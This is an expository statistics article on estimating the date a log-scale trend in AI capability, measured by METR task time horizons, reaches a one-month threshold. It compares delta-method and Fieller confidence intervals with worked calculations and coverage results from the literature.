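# Confidence intervals for the date a fitted trend reaches a capability threshold

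## How a fitted trend gives a crossing date

A crossing date is the date at which a trend line reaches a chosen level, called the threshold. Forecasters of artificial intelligence estimate it by plotting a measure of capability against the release dates of past models, fitting a straight line through the points and extending the line until it meets the threshold. Chemists, physicians and economists do the same calculation under other names. Because the calculation divides one uncertain number by another, the confidence interval usually extends further on the late side of the estimate than on the early side. When the slope of the line is poorly known, the interval may have no latest date.

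### The time horizon

One measure that forecasters extend in this way is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person between a second and 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025.

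A time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not how long an AI works on them, though the name can suggest otherwise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

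The threshold that Kwa and colleagues chose is one month of work, which they put at 167 hours because people do not work around the clock. Part of their reasoning is that a new employee starts to be useful after about that long, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job in the same way. (Each model's horizon itself comes out of a fitted curve, a complication that can wait. For now it is one number per model.)

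### Log and logit scales

The horizon seems to multiply by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Taking logarithms turns equal factors into equal steps, so it makes sense to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line through the raw horizons would be useless, because o3's horizon is about 3,300 times GPT-2's. The early models would all be close to zero on the chart, and the last few points would determine the slope.

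With logarithms to base 2, one step up the scale is one doubling. On this scale, with time in minutes, GPT-2 is at −4.9, o3 is at 6.8 and the one-month threshold is at 13.3, so o3 was about 6.5 doublings short of a month. The slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in years. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about 1.76 doublings a year.

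Many other AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, and a percentage needs a different treatment because it cannot pass 100. A straight line through percentages sooner or later predicts a score of 110%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores generally follow a rough S-shape over time, flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. The logit transform straightens that S. For a score written as a fraction p,

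logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The climb from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than the climb from 50% to 90%, which seems right if the last questions are the hard ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fitted frontier scores with an S-curve whose inside is a straight line, which is the same shape that a straight line on the logit scale gives. The two fits need not agree exactly, since the transform magnifies small errors near the ceiling.

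The logit of exactly 100% is infinite, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, moves extreme scores slightly inward before the transform. A straight line on the logit scale also never reaches 100%, so a crossing date needs a lower threshold, such as 90% or 95%, and the date depends a good deal on which is used. Benchmarks also stop being informative near the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the best score to date on 14 benchmarks and treats a benchmark as saturated above 90%. For each benchmark, it selects between two S-shaped curves and a straight line based on the data. The logit line is therefore one of several shapes that could be fitted.

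### The fitted line

Suppose there are n models. Model i has release date xᵢ and score yᵢ, already on the log or logit scale. The working assumption is that

yᵢ = α + βxᵢ + errorᵢ

where α (the intercept) and β (the slope) belong to the underlying trend and nobody knows them. The method of least squares estimates them by the line for which the squared vertical gaps between points and line add up to the smallest total. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average date and average score, and Sₓₓ for the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)². The estimates are

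b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Sₓₓ  and  a = ȳ − b·x̄

The second formula has a useful consequence: the fitted line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), the middle of the data.

The residuals are the gaps left between the data points and the fitted line. Their typical size, the residual standard error s, is the square root of the sum of their squares divided by n − 2. The divisor is n − 2 because fitting the line estimates two numbers, its slope and its height. We use s to calculate standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary if the same models had come out on the same dates with fresh random errors. The standard error is s/√Sₓₓ for the slope and s/√n for the height of the line at the average date. The slope's standard error shrinks as the release dates spread out, so ten models released over six years fix the slope much more firmly than ten released in one year.

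A confidence interval turns such errors into a range. Under the standard definition, given in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007), a rule for computing a set from the sample has confidence level 95% if the set contains the true value with probability at least 95%, whatever that value is. The set is exact if the probability is exactly 95% and conservative if it is higher. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the computed set contains the true value, and an approximate method with a stated level of 95% can have coverage well below that. The percentage describes the procedure over many samples, so it does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. In AI forecasting the repeated samples are imaginary, since there is only one history of model releases. Coverage is still meaningful there, but it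 depends heavily on how the errors are described.

### From the line to a date

Call the threshold y₀. The crossing date x₀ is the date at which α + βx₀ = y₀, so

x₀ = (y₀ − α) / β

and the estimate replaces α and β by a and b. This form is correct but hard to think with. The intercept is the height of the line at date zero, which may be the year 0 or some other date far outside the data, and any error in the slope drags the intercept along with it. Substituting a = ȳ − b·x̄ gives something more readable:

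estimated crossing date = x̄ + (y₀ − ȳ) / b

The crossing date is the average date plus the time the trend takes to rise from the average score, ȳ, to the threshold. That time is the gap in score divided by the slope, b. In this centred form, the errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated under the usual assumptions, so it is easy to see how much each adds to the uncertainty in the date.

In an invented example, five models come out at years 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their average score is 4 (a horizon of 16 minutes), the slope is one doubling a year, and the residual standard error is a quarter of a doubling. These values give an Sₓₓ of 10, a standard error of 0.079 for the slope and one of 0.112 for the average score. The table gives the crossing dates for three thresholds and how far each date moves when either the slope or the average score is off by one standard error.

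| Threshold (doublings) | Task length | Crossing date | Average score off | Slope off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 minutes | year 3 | 1.3 months either way | 0.9 months earlier or 1.0 later |
| 7 | about 2 hours | year 5 | 1.3 months either way | 2.6 months earlier or 3.1 later |
| 14 | about 273 hours | year 12 | 1.3 months either way | 8.8 months earlier or 10.3 later |

An error in the average score shifts the whole line up or down by the same amount everywhere. An error in the slope rotates the line about its middle, so its effect grows with distance from that point. The slope error hardly matters inside the data, but eight years beyond the last model it accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. The last column is also lopsided, because a slope that is too low delays the crossing by more than a slope that is too high by the same amount brings it forward.

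Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors in METR's horizon estimates are highly correlated across models, because all the models face the same tasks and a batch of unusually easy ones lengthens every model's estimated horizon. This breaks the assumption of independent errors, but a shared error mostly shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If every horizon were ten times too long, the line would sit 3.3 doublings too high, and at 207 days per doubling the true crossing would come a little under two years later than the estimate, however distant the threshold. An error in the slope shifts the crossing date by more the further away the threshold is.

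The crossing date is when the fitted line reaches the threshold. Individual models scatter around the line, so one above it may reach the threshold earlier. In the invented example, a model one residual standard error above the line is three months ahead of it.

### Why the ratio has no mean

If the errors are normal (bell-shaped), both y₀ − ȳ and b are normal, so the estimated crossing date is a fixed date plus the ratio of two normal quantities. The mean and variance of such a ratio are undefined.

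The ratio has no average because b can fall near zero. For a tiny positive number ε, the chance that b lands between ε/2 and ε is proportional to ε. The ratio there is of the order of 1/ε, so this range adds a roughly fixed amount to the average, whatever ε is. Halving ε repeatedly gives infinitely many such ranges, each adding about the same amount, so their total is infinite. Slopes just below zero contribute an infinite negative amount in the same way, and the difference between the two infinities is undefined.

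Ratios like this appear in many fields. Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, recalls meeting one in the early 1960s in a medical study where the estimated life span of red blood cells depended on the intercept of a fitted line. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, work through eight cases from economics, including the national income at which pollution stops rising. They describe these ratios as following the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for it to have a mean. That is strictly true only when the numerator and denominator are both centred on zero, but Marsaglia's general formula contains the Cauchy curve as a factor, and the ratio still has heavy tails.

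In the invented example, the slope is more than twelve standard errors above zero, so no feasible simulation would produce a slope near zero. Marsaglia notes more generally that many ratios met in practice are close to normal, and he offers a rule for when to treat them as normal. In the centred form, the rule requires the slope to be more than four standard errors from zero and the threshold to be within about 2.3 standard errors of the average score. A forecaster can often meet the first condition, but no real extrapolation can meet the second, because it puts the threshold in the middle of the data. The most distant threshold in the table is 89 standard errors away. Failing the rule does not prove that the ratio is far from normal, but the rule then gives no assurance that it is close. If the true slope were only two standard errors above zero, the estimated slope would be negative in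 about one repeated sample in 44. Averages of simulated crossing dates would then keep jumping as more simulations were added, so medians and percentiles are the quantities to report.

### What every interval takes for granted

All of this assumes that the straight line is the right shape and that it continues. METR found that for models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line through the raw values or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). In its January post on a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found the same 196-day doubling time since 2019 with the new measurements as with the old, though the fit was slightly less linear. This is decent evidence about the past, but it cannot rule out a curve that levels off later, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. METR also notes that if such a curve were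 fitted, small changes in the data would give wildly different ceilings.

The period a trend is fitted to can matter as much as its shape. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days when they fitted only the 2024 models, instead of 207. Starting from o3, the 6.5 doublings needed to reach one month take about 3.7 years at the slower pace and about 2.5 at the faster. The standard error from either fit leaves out this gap of about 14 months. These figures extrapolate from o3 alone, and the long-run line crosses later because o3 lies above it. Kwa and colleagues say that future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work make up "the majority of our uncertainty", and that their sensitivity analysis includes neither. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the threshold of a month of work is ten times that.

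Given the line, there are several ways to put an interval around the date:

- The delta method replaces the ratio by a straight-line approximation near its estimate and gives a symmetric interval.
- Fieller's theorem tests every possible date against the fitted line and keeps those that the test does not reject.
- Calibration theory, which grew up around laboratory instruments, compares solving the fitted line for x with fitting x against y from the start.
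- The bootstrap refits the trend to many resampled versions of the data and uses the spread of the resulting dates.
- Bayesian analysis combines the data with prior probabilities for the trend and gives a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the final probability.

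## Seven models from 2023 to 2025: two intervals worked out

The delta method and Fieller's theorem both start from an ordinary fitted line, so one small data set can be used to compare them. METR's January 2026 post provides one. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, and re-measured 14 of its 33 models. The post lists the old and new horizons for seven of those 14.

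| Model | Release date | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Score (doublings) | Distance from fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.81 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | 1.85 | −0.94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.91 | −0.33 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.92 | +0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 | 6.66 | −0.21 |
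| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.74 | +0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.32 | +0.11 |

The Claude models come from Anthropic and the others from OpenAI. 0314 and 1106 are the dates of two versions of GPT-4. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes. The last column gives each model's residual, in doublings, from the line fitted below.

The fitted values and crossing dates below are hand calculations from this table, meant to illustrate the methods and not to forecast. METR's own trend lines use more models than these seven. The example uses the January horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's horizon, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

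### The line and its slope

The average release date is 28 November 2024, and the average score is 5.60 doublings, or about 49 minutes. Least squares gives a slope of 2.65 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.245. The slope divided by its standard error is its t-statistic, 10.8, which measures how clearly the slope differs from zero. The residual standard error s is 0.60 doublings, and Sₓₓ, the spread of the release dates, is 5.94 when time is in years.

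The threshold of 167 hours is 13.29 doublings above one minute and 7.69 doublings above the average score. At 2.65 doublings a year, the line reaches the threshold 2.91 years after the average date, in late October 2027.

No model in the table came out between November 2023 and February 2025, so the fit is close to a comparison of two early models with five late ones. The two versions of GPT-4 account for 68% of Sₓₓ, which is a large part of why the slope looks so well determined.

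A forecaster turns a standard error into a 95% interval by multiplying it by a critical t-value, which is 1.96 when there is plenty of data. Here, seven points minus the two numbers that define the line leave only five degrees of freedom, so the estimate of s could easily be too low. The critical value rises to 2.571 to allow for that.

### An interval for the doubling time

The slope's interval is 2.65 ± 2.571 × 0.245, or 2.02 to 3.28 doublings a year. Forecasters usually quote the reciprocal of the slope, the doubling time, which is 138 days here.

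The simplest way to get an interval for a reciprocal is to take the reciprocals of the original interval's ends and swap them. A slope of 3.28 doublings a year means one doubling every 111 days, and a slope of 2.02 means one every 181 days, so the interval is 111 to 181 days. This involves no further approximation, because when both slope limits are positive, the doubling-time interval contains the true doubling time exactly when the slope interval contains the true slope. Both intervals therefore have the same 95% coverage.

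The interval extends from 27 days below the estimate of 138 days to 43 days above it. The delta method gives a symmetric interval of 105 to 171 days, which is too low at both ends.

METR gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. That is narrower than the 111 to 181 days for the seven models, partly because METR used more models. METR's interval also measures how much the doubling time would vary with a new draw of tasks, because METR resampled its tasks and runs. The seven-model interval is instead based on how far the models scatter around a straight line.

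### The delta method

The crossing date is also a ratio, but its numerator is uncertain too. The centred formula was

x̂₀ = x̄ + (y₀ − ȳ) / b

where the hat marks an estimate. Two quantities in it carry error, the average score ȳ and the slope b. The delta method works out how far the date moves for a small error in each, and treats that rate of movement as constant.

If ȳ is too high by a small amount δ, the estimated date is too early by δ/b. If b is too high by a small amount ε, the date is too early by roughly (x̂₀ − x̄)·ε/b, because overestimating the slope by a small percentage shortens the time from x̄ to x̂₀ by about the same percentage. The second result is approximate because dividing by the slope makes the date a curved function of it, and the delta method replaces that curve with its tangent at the estimate.

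The errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

standard error of x̂₀ ≈ (s/b) · √( 1/n + (x̂₀ − x̄)² / Sₓₓ )

and the interval is x̂₀ ± t times this, with t the critical value.

For the seven models, the average score has a standard error of 0.226 doublings, or 31 days at 138 days per doubling. The slope's standard error is 9.3% of the slope, and 9.3% of the 1,061 days from the average date to the crossing is 98 days. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors is 103 days. The slope accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. Multiplying the 103 days by 2.571 gives 265 days either way, so the 95% interval runs from early February 2027 to mid-July 2028.

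In *investr*, a paper on software for this kind of problem, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban call the delta-method interval a Wald interval and point out that it always exists and is always symmetric. This is convenient, but it means the method gives two dates even when the data barely show a trend.

### Fieller's method: test every date

Fieller's approach avoids approximating the ratio. Ordinary regression theory can test the hypothesis that the true line reaches 167 hours on 1 July 2027, because this hypothesis concerns the line's height at a known date. The test rejects the hypothesis if the fitted line's height on that date is too many standard errors from the threshold.

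At a candidate date x, the fitted height is ȳ + b(x − x̄), with standard error

s · √( 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sₓₓ )

The test statistic T is the fitted height minus the threshold, divided by this standard error. If the true line equals the threshold at x, T follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A 95% test therefore rejects the candidate when T is below −2.571 or above 2.571, and keeps it otherwise. The table shows the test results for five dates.

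| Candidate date | Fitted height | Height minus threshold | Standard error | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 11.13 | −2.16 | 0.56 | −3.85 | rejected |
| 1 July 2027 | 12.45 | −0.84 | 0.67 | −1.25 | kept |
| 1 January 2028 | 13.78 | +0.49 | 0.79 | 0.62 | kept |
| 1 October 2028 | 15.76 | +2.47 | 0.97 | 2.55 | kept |
| 1 January 2029 | 16.43 | +3.14 | 1.03 | 3.05 | rejected |

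On 1 January 2027 the fitted line is at about 37 hours, more than two doublings below the threshold. Errors of this size can't explain a gap that large, so the test rejects the date. By October 2028 the line is nearly two and a half doublings above the threshold. This gap is larger, but the line's height is also much less certain by then, so the test only just keeps the date.

The Fieller set consists of all the dates that the test does not reject. A 95% test wrongly rejects the true crossing date in 5% of samples, so the set contains that date in the other 95%. This holds because T, evaluated at the true date, has the same distribution whatever that date is. Von Luxburg and Franz call this the most important property of the statistic, since otherwise the critical value would depend on the unknown date. Under the model's assumptions, the coverage is exactly 95% even with seven points, and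 the estimated date does not need to be normally distributed or even have a mean.

Edgar Fieller, a British statistician, published the method in 1940 in a paper on standardising insulin and gave a fuller treatment in 1954. Irwin wrote in 1942, in *On the Calculation of the Error of Biological Assays*, that Bliss had calculated such limits for a numerical example in 1935 and that Eisenhart had published a derivation for a particular case in 1939.

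### From the test to a formula

Nobody has to test the dates one by one, because the condition for keeping a date can be solved for the date. Write D for the time from the average date to the candidate, x − x̄, and G for the gap y₀ − ȳ. The test keeps the date when T² is at most t², which means

(bD − G)² ≤ t²s² · ( 1/n + D²/Sₓₓ )

Both sides contain D², so this is a quadratic inequality. Collecting terms gives

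(b² − t²s²/Sₓₓ)·D² − 2bG·D + (G² − t²s²/n) ≤ 0

With time in years, the seven models give

6.607·D² − 40.71·D + 58.80 ≤ 0

The quadratic's first coefficient is positive, so its curve is U-shaped and lies below zero between its two roots, 2.31 and 3.85 years. These are counted from 28 November 2024, so Fieller's interval runs from late March 2027 to early October 2028.

The first coefficient decides what kind of set comes out. Dividing it by b² gives 1 − g, where

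g = t²s² / (b²Sₓₓ) = (critical t-value / slope's t-statistic)²

For the seven models, g is (2.571/10.8)², or 0.057. When g is below 1, as it is here, the slope differs significantly from zero at the chosen confidence level and the set is a bounded interval. When g exceeds 1, the U turns upside down and the set is unbounded in at least one direction. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases g because the critical value is larger.

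In terms of g, the two ends are

x̄ + [ (x̂₀ − x̄) ± (t·s/b) · √( (1 − g)/n + (x̂₀ − x̄)²/Sₓₓ ) ] / (1 − g)

This is Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's formula for the date at which the line itself reaches a fixed level, rearranged around the average date. Setting g to zero gives exactly the delta interval.

Fox (1991), in *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models*, wrote the same kind of quadratic in matrix form so that it also works for regressions with several explanatory variables. In his example, he fits the regression to 31 observations of gasoline yield and four other quantities. He then treats one of the temperatures for a 32nd observation as unknown and estimates it as 174, with a 95% interval of 133 to 212. The recorded value was 190. A forecaster could use this version to estimate a crossing date from a trend that also adjusts for other variables, such as the computing power each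 model used.

### A horizontal slice through the confidence band

The same interval can be read from a chart that shows, at each date, the fitted height plus and minus 2.571 times its standard error. The upper and lower points form two curves, and the region between them is the line's 95% confidence band. The band is narrowest at the average date and widens in both directions. Irwin noted that its two edges are the branches of a hyperbola.

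A horizontal line at the threshold lies inside the band on exactly the dates when the fitted height is within 2.571 standard errors of the threshold. That is the condition for keeping a date, so the Fieller interval is the stretch of the line inside the band. It runs from late March 2027, when the upper edge of the band reaches 167 hours, to early October 2028, when the lower edge does.

A vertical slice through the same band gives the uncertainty about the trend's height on a given day, while the horizontal slice gives the uncertainty about the day the trend reaches a given height. The vertical interval is symmetric on the log scale. On the estimated crossing date in October 2027, it runs from about 44 hours to about 633.

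Greenwell and Schubert Kabban illustrate the horizontal reading with 14 crystals, each weighed after a different growing time. Their fitted line reaches an average weight of 8 grams after 15.9 hours, and the confidence band gives a 95% interval of 14.7 to 17.2 hours. They distinguish this interval from one read from the prediction band, which is wider because it allows for the scatter of a single new observation around the line. For the seven models, the prediction band would give early January 2027 to mid-December 2028. That interval would apply to the release date of one model known only to have a measured horizon of 167 hours, not to the date the trend reaches 167 hours.

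### Why the two intervals nearly agree

| Method | Early end | Estimate | Late end | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | early February 2027 | late October 2027 | mid-July 2028 | 531 days |
| Fieller | late March 2027 | late October 2027 | early October 2028 | 561 days |

The two intervals differ in length by only 6%. Fieller's starts seven weeks later and ends eleven weeks later, which is noticeable but small compared with an interval of a year and a half.

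The value of g explains all of this. Fieller's formula divides by 1 − g, which is 0.943 here. This moves the middle of the interval 64 days later, from 1,061 to 1,125 days after the average date, and makes the interval slightly longer. The slope is 10.8 standard errors above zero, so its 95% interval extends less than a quarter of the estimated slope to either side. The delta method replaces a curve with its tangent, and the curve is nearly straight over a range this narrow.

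Irwin quotes a 1940 British standard that made this a rule. At the 95% level, it recommended the exact formula unless the slope was more than 7.75 times its standard error. The slope fitted to the seven models meets that condition, so the rule doesn't call for the exact formula here. Irwin thought that anyone who had gone as far as checking the rule might as well compute the exact limits, which took little extra work then and takes even less with a spreadsheet.

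He also showed what happens when the slope is estimated less precisely. He used eleven sets of results from different laboratories, all for estimating the dose of vitamin E at which half of mated female rats would produce a litter. In laboratories 3 and 7, the target was about equally far from the average response. Laboratory 7's slope was 5.4 standard errors from zero, and its approximate 95% limits, 87% and 116% of the estimated dose, were close to the exact limits of 85% and 116%. Laboratory 3's slope was only 3.6 standard errors from zero, and its approximate limits were 72% and 139%, while the exact ones were 53% and 128%.

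The delta and Fieller intervals disagree more on a much older data set. In the 18th century, French expeditions helped to measure the length of a degree of latitude in five places to settle whether the Earth is flattened at the poles. Kordas and Petrakos (2017), in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables*, fitted a line to the five lengths and estimated the reciprocal of the flattening, which is the line's intercept divided by its slope. They got 235, against a modern value of 297. The slope was 4.6 standard errors from zero, but five points leave only three degrees of freedom and a critical value of 3.18, so g is about 0.47. The delta interval was 73 to 398, and Fieller's was 139 to 755.

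Kordas and Petrakos also tried the shortcut used above for the doubling time. They treated the intercept as known, inverted the interval for the slope, and got 139 to 752. This is almost the same as Fieller's interval because the intercept was about 700 standard errors from zero, which made its error negligible. The doubling-time interval is the limiting case, a Fieller interval whose numerator is exactly 1.

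### What the errors have to be like

Fieller's interval has exactly 95% coverage only if the errors around the line are independent and normal, with mean zero and the same variance at every date. The delta method needs much the same assumptions and adds an approximation of its own. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of the horizon measurements to some extent. The seven models give several reasons to take the warning seriously.

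The assumption that all the measurements are equally variable looks doubtful. METR's interval for o3 is 1.4 doublings wide, while its interval for GPT-4 1106 is 2.2 doublings wide. The two versions of GPT-4 also contribute 80% of the sum of squared residuals. If the early measurements are noisier, the usual formula overstates the slope's precision, because the noisiest points also have the most influence on the slope. But two large residuals are weak evidence, and a slight bend in the trend could also produce them.

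Normality is nearly impossible to check with seven points. METR's intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 extend further above the estimate than below it, even on a log scale, which suggests some skew. Independence fails because all seven models faced largely the same tasks. A later case covers how much that matters.

The assumption that the errors average zero probably matters more here than normality. Every horizon is calculated from human task times, and METR had measured these for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, estimating the rest. In its March note, METR calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models, the only ones that succeed at many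 long tasks. Using one rough method, METR estimated that correcting for this could lower frontier models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% would move the crossing about six and a half weeks later. If the March correction had lowered all five of the 2025 horizons by the full 20%, the delay would be about 14 weeks. Both later dates fall well inside either interval, but neither interval accounts for this kind of bias.

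The choice of tasks has a larger effect. On METR's old task suite, the same seven models had horizons of 5.4, 8.5, 56, 94, 86, 138 and 289 minutes. Fitting a line to those gives a doubling time of 174 days and a crossing in mid-July 2028, almost nine months later and at the late end of the delta interval. Much of the change comes from the two versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite, making the new line steeper. METR considers the new suite an improvement overall but thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two lines may describe slightly different trends.

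Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its tracker in February 2026, provides a modest check on the trend. The line through the seven January values was then at between seven and eight hours. After the March correction, the model's horizon was just under 12 hours, above the line but within the scatter expected of a single model. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, its horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes.

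## Five models from 2025: why the interval stretches towards later dates

A forecaster who suspects that progress changed pace after 2023 might drop the two versions of GPT-4 and fit the line to the five models from 2025. Those five lie closer to a straight line, and the residual standard error falls from 0.60 doublings to 0.31. But they all came out within nine months, so Sₓₓ falls from 5.94 to 0.34, and the slope's standard error rises from 0.245 to 0.53 doublings a year.

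The slope itself is 3.10 doublings a year, a doubling time of 118 days. It is 5.9 standard errors above zero, which sounds comfortable. But with only five points the critical t-value is 3.18, which makes g 0.29, five times its value for the seven models. The average release date is 19 June 2025 and the average score is 7.11 doublings, or 138 minutes. From there the line takes 729 days to reach 167 hours. (These are again illustrative hand calculations.)

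| Method | Early end | Estimate | Late end | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | mid-May 2026 | mid-June 2027 | late July 2028 | 797 days |
| Fieller | start of October 2026 | mid-June 2027 | late October 2029 | 1,125 days |

The delta interval extends 398 days on each side of the estimate. Fieller's extends 260 days before the estimate and 865 days after it.

### Equal steps in the slope

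Nearly all of this lopsidedness comes from dividing by the slope. The table shows how the crossing date changes when the slope rises or falls in steps of one standard error and the average score stays fixed.

| Slope | Doublings a year | Doubling time | Crossing date | Shift from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors higher | 4.68 | 78 days | mid-October 2026 | 246 days earlier |
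| 2 higher | 4.15 | 88 days | mid-December 2026 | 185 days earlier |
| 1 higher | 3.63 | 101 days | early March 2027 | 106 days earlier |
| As estimated | 3.10 | 118 days | mid-June 2027 | none |
| 1 lower | 2.57 | 142 days | mid-November 2027 | 150 days later |
| 2 lower | 2.04 | 179 days | late June 2028 | 376 days later |
| 3 lower | 1.52 | 241 days | mid-July 2029 | 761 days later |

Each further step up brings the crossing forward by less than the one before it, because the waiting time is already short and can't fall below zero. Each further step down delays the crossing by more than the last, and the third alone delays it by more than a year. The delta method instead assumes that every step, up or down, moves the crossing by 124 days.

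None of these slopes is outlandish. The second row is close to the 89-day doubling time that METR gives for models released since 2024.

The interval stretches further towards later dates because the fitted trend reaches the threshold after the period the data cover. The division by 1 − g in Fieller's formula always moves the middle of the interval away from the average date of the data, which here means later. If the crossing came before the average date, the interval would stretch further towards earlier dates.

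An example from economics stretches in that downward direction. Hirschberg and Lye (2011), in *Two Geometric Representations of Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Linear Combinations*, estimated the unemployment rate at which Australian inflation would hold steady, using 76 quarters of data. They got 5.4%, with a delta interval of 3.1% to 7.7% and a Fieller interval of −10.1% to 6.9%. Their published variances imply that the data fix the fitted line best at an unemployment rate of about 7%. The estimate lies below that, so the long side is the low one. (A negative unemployment rate is impossible, of course, but nothing in the regression rules it out.)

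### Both ends of the delta interval are too early

The delta interval starts four and a half months too early and ends 15 months too early. At its start, in mid-May 2026, the fitted line is at about 16 hours, which is 6.8 standard errors below the threshold. At its end, in late July 2028, the line is only 2.1 standard errors above the threshold. At a correct 95% limit, the distance would be 3.18 standard errors in both cases.

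This is a general pattern, and a little algebra shows why. The error in the average score contributes less than 2% of the variance here, so it can be dropped. Write W for the waiting time from the average date to the estimated crossing. The ends of the two intervals, counted from the average date, are then

delta: W·(1 − √g) and W·(1 + √g)

Fieller: W/(1 + √g) and W/(1 − √g)

The delta method puts the early end of the interval too early by W·g/(1 + √g) and the late end too early by W·g/(1 − √g). When g is between 0 and 1, both errors are positive and the second is larger. For the five models, they are 139 and 467 days.

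Overestimating the slope also makes the estimated date too early and the delta interval too short. Suppose the true waiting time is 729 days. If a sample's slope is two standard errors too high, the estimate is 544 days, with a delta interval of 223 days either way. That interval ends at 767 days, so it barely includes the true value. If the slope is two standard errors too low, the estimate is 1,105 days with 911 either way, which easily includes the true value. Most misses are therefore cases where the true crossing comes after the interval ends.

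If the true line and scatter were exactly those fitted to the five models, the delta interval would end before the true date in about 4.3% of repeated samples and start after it in about 1.0%. This calculation again ignores the error in the average score. Fieller's method would miss 2.5% of the time on each side. The delta method's overall coverage is 94.6%, close enough to 95% that a check of the total alone would not reveal the imbalance. A reader who assumes a 2.5% risk that the interval's end, late July 2028, is too early would understate that risk by nearly half.

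### Coverage in simulations

Statisticians have compared the two methods on artificial data, where they know the true ratio. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran one of the more thorough comparisons in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*, drawing 10,000 samples for each setting. In their basic set-up, the true ratio is 1 and each sample has 20 pairs of normal values. The numerator and denominator are uncorrelated, as they are in the centred formula for a crossing date.

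They varied the power of the t-test on the denominator, meaning the share of samples in which the denominator differs significantly from zero. In the remaining samples, g exceeds 1 and the Fieller set is unbounded. For 95% intervals, they found the following.

| Power | Delta coverage | Fieller coverage | Delta median length | Fieller median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.22 |
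| 90% | 92.9% | 95.1% | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 1.44 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 1.79 | 8.27 |
| 20% | 84.1% | 95.0% | 3.41 | infinite |

If the true slope were as steep as the one fitted to the five models, the power would be about 96%, between the first two rows of the table. At that power, the delta method's coverage is only a percentage point or two too low. The direction of its misses is more troubling, because in every row practically all of them were intervals that ended below the true ratio. Even in a setting where the denominator was practically always significant and the delta method's coverage was 95.1%, 79% of its misses were on that side. Fieller's misses were much closer to even at 99% power, at 44% to 56%. They also became lopsided as the power fell, though Wang and colleagues could tell which side a miss was on only for the bounded intervals.

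The delta method does even worse at higher confidence levels. At 80% power, its 99% interval covered the true ratio 96.9% of the time, missing it about three times as often as it should. When the true ratio was zero, the delta method's intervals covered it too often. But a ratio of zero corresponds to a threshold at the average score, in the middle of the data, so that result gives no reassurance about extrapolation.

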